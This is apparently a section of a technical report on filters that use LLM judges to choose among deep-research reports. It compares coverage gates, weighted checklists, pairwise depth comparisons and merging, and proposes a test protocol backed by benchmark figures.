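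Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is useful only among outputs good enough to use. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, then ran them to see which worked and which gave different results. They also tested stories, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge quality and similarity.

Models trained on preferences produced more useful variety than models trained only on example answers, even though their working programs repeated each other more often. The gain came from having more programs that worked. For example, if a model writes 8 working programs out of 32 and all are different, it has 8 useful results. If a second model writes 24 working programs but only 12 different ones, it has more duplicates but also more useful results. (The study's pairwise measure, as printed, also counts a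 working program and a broken one as different, which makes its scores harder to interpret.)

A filter can't produce this kind of gain on its own, because it only removes reports that already exist, while preference training changes what the model writes. Training a model on the filter's choices may improve the average report enough to offset some of the lost variety, but nobody appears to have tested this on the facets of research reports.

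In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the model's solutions became less varied over six rounds of ordinary self-training. Variety fell faster when the researchers sampled 50 solutions per question instead of 10. A larger pool wasn't enough to preserve variety, because variety depended on which solutions they selected for training.

Their remedy first removes extreme outliers, because selecting only for variety had lowered accuracy. It then starts with one solution and repeatedly adds whichever remaining one most increases the variety of the set. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, combining this method with solutions from earlier rounds raised one measure of varied wording from 0.309 to 0.448. Accuracy barely changed, moving from 71.8% to 72.2%.

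However, more varied text didn't mean that the model could solve more problems. With 50 samples per question on MATH, the combined method raised single-attempt accuracy from 18.6% to 19.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. Reports can likewise vary in wording and structure while all omitting the same facet, so a filter that has to preserve coverage should count facets rather than measure how different the texts look.

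Measures of variety can also favour short texts. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing pairs of short stories for training, each with a preferred story and a rejected one. With an earlier method that selected for variety without controlling length, the preferred stories averaged 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

Their own method requires the preferred story to be better and more varied than the other, and within five words of its length. This reduced the average length difference to about one word. Training on 3,000 such pairs increased the variety of the models' writing, with either small losses or gains in quality. Without a similar control, a filter meant to keep a varied set of reports could keep those that cover each facet in the least depth.

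## Filter designs that reward depth and protect coverage

An operator can protect coverage through the judge's prompt, a separate verdict, or a checklist that reports must pass before they are compared. The operator can also merge the candidates instead of choosing one. No published study appears to have compared these four designs on the same research reports, so the evidence for each comes from different tests.

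### One verdict that names coverage

The simplest design keeps a single verdict and adds an instruction to the prompt, such as one that tells the judge to reject a report if it omits something the question requires. This needs no extra calls, so comparing every pair of four reports in both orders still takes twelve.

*DEER*, the benchmark of expert reports, provides evidence that naming qualities helps. Experts gave each of 45 reports two ratings, and five judge models scored the same reports under increasingly detailed instructions. The table shows agreement among judges as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

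| Instructions to the judge | Pairwise agreement with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Named dimensions | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 101 rubric items | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Rubric items and expert guidance for the task | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Experts with each other | 0.79 | |

Naming the dimensions made the judges agree more with the experts but less with each other, perhaps because each model weighted the dimensions differently. The judges scored reports one at a time, so the effect on direct comparisons could differ.

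With this design, the operator can't tell from the verdict how much coverage counted. A prompt that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline for CompareDR makes this easier to tell. In a single call, the judge gives an overall verdict and a verdict on each of five dimensions, all with a reason and a strength from 0 (a tie) to 2 (a substantial advantage). The prompt tells the judge not to copy the overall winner into the dimensions, or the reverse. If one of the dimensions is coverage, the operator can count how often the overall winner lost on it. But all six verdicts come from the same reading, so a halo effect could still make them agree.

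### Separate verdicts and how to combine them

A stricter version uses separate calls, one to judge only which report is deeper and the other to judge only which covers more of the required facets. This doubles the number of calls to 24 for four reports, and the operator then needs a rule for combining the results.

The three-report example shows how much the rule matters. In the table, each report's depth score is its words per facet divided by B's 560, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

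| Report | Coverage | Depth | Weighted sum, half each | Geometric mean | Threshold of 0.8 for coverage, then depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Passes, loses to C |
| B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Rejected |
| C | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Passes, wins |

A weighted sum lets depth make up for missing coverage at a constant rate, however low coverage is. With equal weights, A and B tie. A wins if coverage gets slightly more than half the weight, and B wins if it gets slightly less. No choice of weights makes C win, although many readers might prefer it as a compromise.

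A geometric mean of coverage and depth penalizes a drop in either score more when that score is already low. If coverage drops from 0.9 to 0.8, depth has to rise by 12.5% to compensate, but if coverage drops from 0.2 to 0.1, depth has to double. Huang and colleagues use a geometric mean in DRBench Pro for this reason. It can't separate the three reports here because they are the same length, so coverage times words per facet is the same for all of them.

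With a coverage threshold, depth cannot compensate for coverage that falls below it. Coverage beyond the threshold earns no extra credit, so A gains nothing by covering the one facet that C omits.

Pairwise verdicts create a further problem because they produce wins rather than scores. On coverage, A wins twice, C once and B never. On depth, the order is reversed, so all three reports tie with two wins each. Verdicts that include the strength of the preference, like those in CompareDR, would help break such ties.

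Comparing reports on coverage also can't reveal a facet that all of them omit. To reject a report for that omission, the filter needs a list of what the question requires.

### The coverage gate

A coverage gate uses such a list before it compares depth. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the checklist from the question and a set of sources, before reading any candidate. Give each point a weight, and label as mandatory any point without which the report would be of little use.
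2. Have a judge mark each point present or absent in each report and quote the passage that satisfies it.
3. Calculate each report's weighted coverage. Reject any report that falls below the threshold or lacks a mandatory point.
4. Compare the remaining reports in pairs for depth alone, with each pair in both orders, and keep the one with the most wins.
5. Send the rejected reports back to the writer with a list of their missing points. Mark the revised versions again, and let those that pass join the comparison. If no report passes after a fixed number of rounds, tell the user which points are still missing.

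The order of the first two steps matters because a checklist written from the candidates would tend to favour whichever report supplied the most points.

In the three-report example, a judge that looks only at depth picks B. A coverage gate with a threshold of 0.8 rejects B, whose coverage is 0.625, and passes A and C. The depth comparison then picks C, which has 400 words per facet to A's 350. C covers two more facets than B but analyses each in less depth. Raising the threshold above 0.875 would make A the winner, and lowering it to 0.625 would let B win again. The operator therefore has to set the threshold by judging what the reader needs, but that judgement is at least explicit.

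The result of revision depends on the length limit. B needs two more facets to pass. If it has to stay at 2,800 words, it can cover all seven facets in 400 words each, which makes it equivalent to C. If it can grow to 3,920 words, it can give each facet 560 words and beat C on depth. Returning a report with a list of omissions but no extra space would often just add coverage by reducing depth.

The gate can use fewer model calls than comparing every pair. For four candidates, it takes one call to write the checklist and four to mark the reports. If only two pass, comparing them takes two more calls, for a total of seven. If all four pass, comparing every pair takes 12 more, for a total of 17. These totals exclude revision and human review.

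### How LiveResearchBench divides the work

In LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues also use checklists for coverage and pairwise comparison for depth, but they present the two results separately and don't reject reports below a threshold. GPT-5 drafts each checklist from the question, and experts check and correct it. The judges compare the depth of each pair of reports in both presentation orders.

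The researchers had also tried having a judge give each report a single rating, such as 0 to 10, using a description of each score. Agreement with people was below 60% for every quality they tested, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. If a judge's initial assessment was favourable, it rarely examined the report in detail.

The reported 92.5% human agreement rate for depth comes from an indirect test. It used 40 pairs of reports on which three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet) had not all agreed. A human expert compared the reports, read the judges' reasons, and then chose the best judgement. The expert favoured Gemini, GPT-5 or both in 92.5% of cases. This supports using those two models instead of Claude, but it doesn't show that their combined verdict was right 92.5% of the time. On another 40 pairs, where all three judges agreed, the human verdict matched theirs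 95% of the time. This is more direct evidence, though pairs on which every judge agrees are probably easier.

The coverage figure is even weaker. On each of 72 checklist items, the human expert's mark matched at least one of the two models, Gemini and GPT-5. Each mark is a yes or a no, so one model had to match whenever the two disagreed. The result shows only that the expert never overruled the models when they agreed.

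Gemini and GPT-5 gave different marks on 10.6% of coverage items. If a judge got each of eight marks wrong at about that rate, say 10% of the time and independently, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would pass B less than 2% of the time, but it would also reject C 48% of the time and A 19% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent markings would cut the chance of rejecting C to about 18%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so reports close to the threshold should get a second judge or a human check.

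### Points the checklist lacks

A gate can't protect a facet that the checklist's author didn't think of. It could even make coverage worse by rejecting a report that discusses that facet and passing one that doesn't.

One remedy is to pool points from several sources. *RubricAtlas* does this by collecting questions from expert reports of the same type. About ten reports per type recovered much of the full pool's coverage and produced a similar ranking of systems. Using only the questions from a task's own source reports changed the leading system on half of the tasks. Random sets of questions of the same size changed it on 45%, so much of the instability seems to come from the shorter list.

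Pooling also makes a high threshold harder to justify. In the typical report type, the average expert report answered only 54% of the pooled questions, and 53% of those that at least three other reports supported. A threshold of 0.8 on an unweighted pool would therefore reject most of the expert reports that supplied the questions. An operator can use a long pooled list to find possible omissions, but someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

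Checklist points can also come from reports by other systems. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper on a system that writes sales research, started with 90 questions based on expertise and company data. A language model then added 83 more from reports by OpenAI, Gemini and DeerFlow. To keep the checklist independent, the operator should use reports by systems that aren't supplying candidates.

Having a model shorten the pool can undo much of this gain. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) tested this on comments for scientific papers. On 93 papers, lists of 32 concerns from two models recovered 38.7% and 42.3% of the reference concerns, and the combined list recovered 53.5%. In a separate test on ten papers, a pool of 256 concerns had a weighted coverage of 79.3%. The best 32 items could have kept all of that, but selectors given only the paper kept 40% to 44%. A human reviewer should therefore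 see the points a model proposes to drop.

### Bare mentions

A report can pass a lenient checklist by spending one sentence on each missing facet, and partial credit can still let such a report through. ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) has a judge give 1 for a satisfied criterion, 0.5 for a partly satisfied one and 0 otherwise. If B adds a sentence on each of its three missing facets and gets half credit for them, its coverage rises from 0.625 to 0.81. It then passes the threshold of 0.8 and wins on depth, although it tells the reader almost nothing about those three facets.

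Partial credit also made the judges less consistent, and the drop was larger than in DRBench Pro. When Sharma and colleagues counted partly satisfied criteria as failures, agreement between model judges and people was 0.72–0.76 (macro-F1). When they treated partly satisfied as a third category, agreement fell to 0.53–0.57. Some drop is natural when there are more categories to confuse. The change didn't affect the ranking of the three systems they tested.

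A gate can avoid both problems by grading each point and then counting only the points with high grades. *Don't Stop Early* uses a five-point scale, with a 2 for broad themes without specifics and a 4 when one or two important elements are missing. It reports both the average score and the share of questions that score at least 4. Counting only those questions, B's added sentences would not raise its score, but the writer could still see from the grades which points were close to passing.

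Better-worded criteria can also help. In ResearchRubrics, adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement between judges and people by one to three points, while having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. An operator can ask a model to suggest criteria, but should be careful about letting it elaborate on them.

### Justified focus

A report may omit a facet because it matters little to the reader. An unweighted gate would reject that report and pass one that covers many trivial points briefly. Weighting facets by importance can prevent this. Suppose the five facets B covers have weight 3 each and the three it omits have weight 1 each. B's coverage is then 15/18, or 0.83, so it passes the gate and wins on depth.

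With weights alone, a report that omits one of the important facets but covers everything else on the same checklist also gets 15/18. The gate therefore needs its separate rule for mandatory points.

The threshold has to suit the checklist too. Gemini Deep Research, the best of the three systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, averaged 61.5% when partly satisfied criteria counted as failures. Their rubrics assess reasoning and presentation as well as coverage, and the systems date from 2025. Five of 17 systems averaged above 80% on LiveResearchBench's coverage checklists. An operator who adopts a threshold of 0.8 without a trial run could reject nearly all reports or almost none.

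Someone still has to choose the points and weights. In ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. These reviewers had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject. For DEER, specialists wrote guidance for each task listing what an adequate report should contain, and others in the same field reviewed it. The judges agreed most with the experts and with each other when they had this guidance as well as the general rubric. The test had only 45 reports, but it suggests that task-specific guidance helps more than a longer list of general criteria.

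That knowledge takes many hours to gather. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 questions, or about 28 hours per question, and LiveResearchBench took about 15 hours per question. These figures cover the construction of each whole benchmark, so a checklist alone would take less time. For a single question with four candidates, an operator will probably have to settle for a checklist drafted by a model and briefly reviewed by a person.

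### Merging the candidates

Selection discards any points found only in the losing reports. Merging is meant to keep them by having a model write a new report from all the candidates. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Heavy Mode" in which several agents research the question in parallel and another model combines their condensed reports.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured how many points survive when a model merges several answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without web access. Grok 4.6 then merged the three answers to each question in two ways. In direct merging, it wrote a new answer from the three in one call. In two-stage merging, it organised their claims, conflicts, sources and calculations into notes in one call, then wrote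 an answer from the question and those notes in a second. DeepSeek Flash marked every answer against the same criteria.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Met after direct merging | Met after two-stage merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two | 582 | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| None | 933 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The counts also make it possible to compare merging with selection. A candidate chosen at random would meet 60.0% of the criteria on average. Direct merging met 62.9%, two-stage merging met 65.5%, and the three candidates together met 73.5%. Merging therefore recovered some of what selection discards, but even the better method lost about half of the points that only one candidate had. (The criteria cover accuracy, presentation and citations as well as content, so this is a broader measure than coverage of facets.)

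On the overall score, merging had little advantage over a good choice of candidate. Two-stage merging averaged 70.98, while always keeping Claude Opus 5's answer would have averaged 70.52. Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate would have averaged 72.35, though no real filter can choose that well. The advantage of two stages over one is also uncertain. Two-stage merging scored 1.87 points higher than direct merging overall, but 1.69 points lower on the 68 questions where both methods had used the same labelled version of Grok. It also wrote about three times as many tokens.

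Merging can raise or lower an answer's score, as two of the questions show. On New Zealand's structural-steel market, the merged answer combined one candidate's employment estimates with another's method for replacing missing data, and it scored higher than all three candidates. On insurance for journalists in the Balkans, the merged answer scored lower than all three. An unsupported ranking of insurers had been excluded in the notes, and the answer included repeated caveats about whether the user's budget was enough. Some of that caution may have been right, but it earned little credit on the checklist.

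The results are more favourable for several runs of one system. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) used the same model to generate eight runs for each ResearchRubrics question and to combine them. Their own method, AggAgent, lets the merging model search the records of all the runs, including the pages read during each run. The table gives average rubric scores.

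| Model | One run | Selected by the model's stated confidence | Merged from final reports | Merged from summaries of the runs | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.5 | 37.7 | 36.8 | 31.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.5 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

The selection column is a poor stand-in for a pairwise judge because stated confidence barely correlated with quality on these questions. A fairer comparison had AggAgent pick the best run instead of writing a new report. Picking did much worse than merging on research tasks, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to good material being spread across the runs.

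The table also shows that merging does not always improve the score. Combining only the final reports scored slightly worse than a single run for GLM-4.7-Flash, and summarising the runs first lowered the score for two of the three models. The summaries probably removed details that the rubrics required. AggAgent could consult the original records, and it added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

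Other studies disagree about how general the advantage is. *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues) found that merging consistently beat best-of-N selection on three benchmarks in 11 languages. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues that selection can work equally well and cites earlier findings that merged outputs often just copy one input. That paper concerns reasoning problems, where one candidate may be entirely right. Research reports are more likely to have different strengths, so merging is more useful for them.

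*Argus* (2026) reports that merging independent runs brings diminishing returns because their evidence overlaps, and that the runs eventually exceed what the merging model can read. Its alternative is to assign each new search a specific gap in a shared record of the evidence. An operator with a checklist could do something similar by directing new searches at points missing from every candidate.

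A checklist could also help with merging. After marking the candidates, the operator can list the points that only one of them covers, give that list to the merging model, and check which ones survive in the merged report. This seems a sensible response to the 51.1% survival rate, but no published test appears to have measured how well it works. The merged report also needs enough space. Combining B's five facets at 560 words each with A's treatment of the other three at 350 words each takes 3,850 words. With only 2,800 words, the merging model would have to choose between depth and coverage, as the original writers did.

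### A test an operator can run

An operator can measure how a filter affects coverage by comparing three ways of choosing reports: at random, with the pairwise judge alone, and with the gate followed by the depth comparison. An operator who is considering merging can add it as a fourth method. All the methods should use the same questions and candidate reports, and the judge should use the same depth prompt with and without the gate.

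The most important precaution is to measure coverage with a second checklist that the filter never uses. If the operator uses the gate's own list, the selected reports will almost certainly look more complete, because the gate rejected reports that did badly on it. A different person should write the second list from the question and sources, without seeing the first. Splitting one list in half takes less work, but both halves would omit whatever the author overlooked.

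The operator then scores every candidate on the second checklist and for depth, preferably using a model family that the filter did not use. The average score across all candidates equals the expected score of random selection, so the operator doesn't need to draw any at random. For each question, the operator subtracts this average from the score of the report that each method chose.

If these differences in coverage have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, about 70 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.05. With four candidates per question, that means 280 reports, which would cost about $280 at the $1 per report that Koshkin and colleagues paid, plus the cost of judging. A smaller trial could still detect a large loss of coverage.

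People should check a sample of the model's marks, including points marked absent, since the model may have overlooked a passage. They should also compare some of the selected reports without knowing which method chose them, judging depth and completeness separately. If they often disagree with the model's marks, the operator should correct the measurements before drawing conclusions about the filter.

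If no candidate passes the gate on a question, the operator can count that question separately and use the most complete candidate for the comparison. Leaving such questions out would make the gate look better than it is, because they are probably the hardest.

If the judge's choices have lower coverage than the average candidate, the filter is gaining depth by losing coverage. If the judge's choices cover as much as the gate's, the gate may not be worth using. If the gate improves coverage on its own checklist but not on the second one, the operator should revise the gate's checklist before raising the threshold, since a higher threshold would only select more strongly for the same points.
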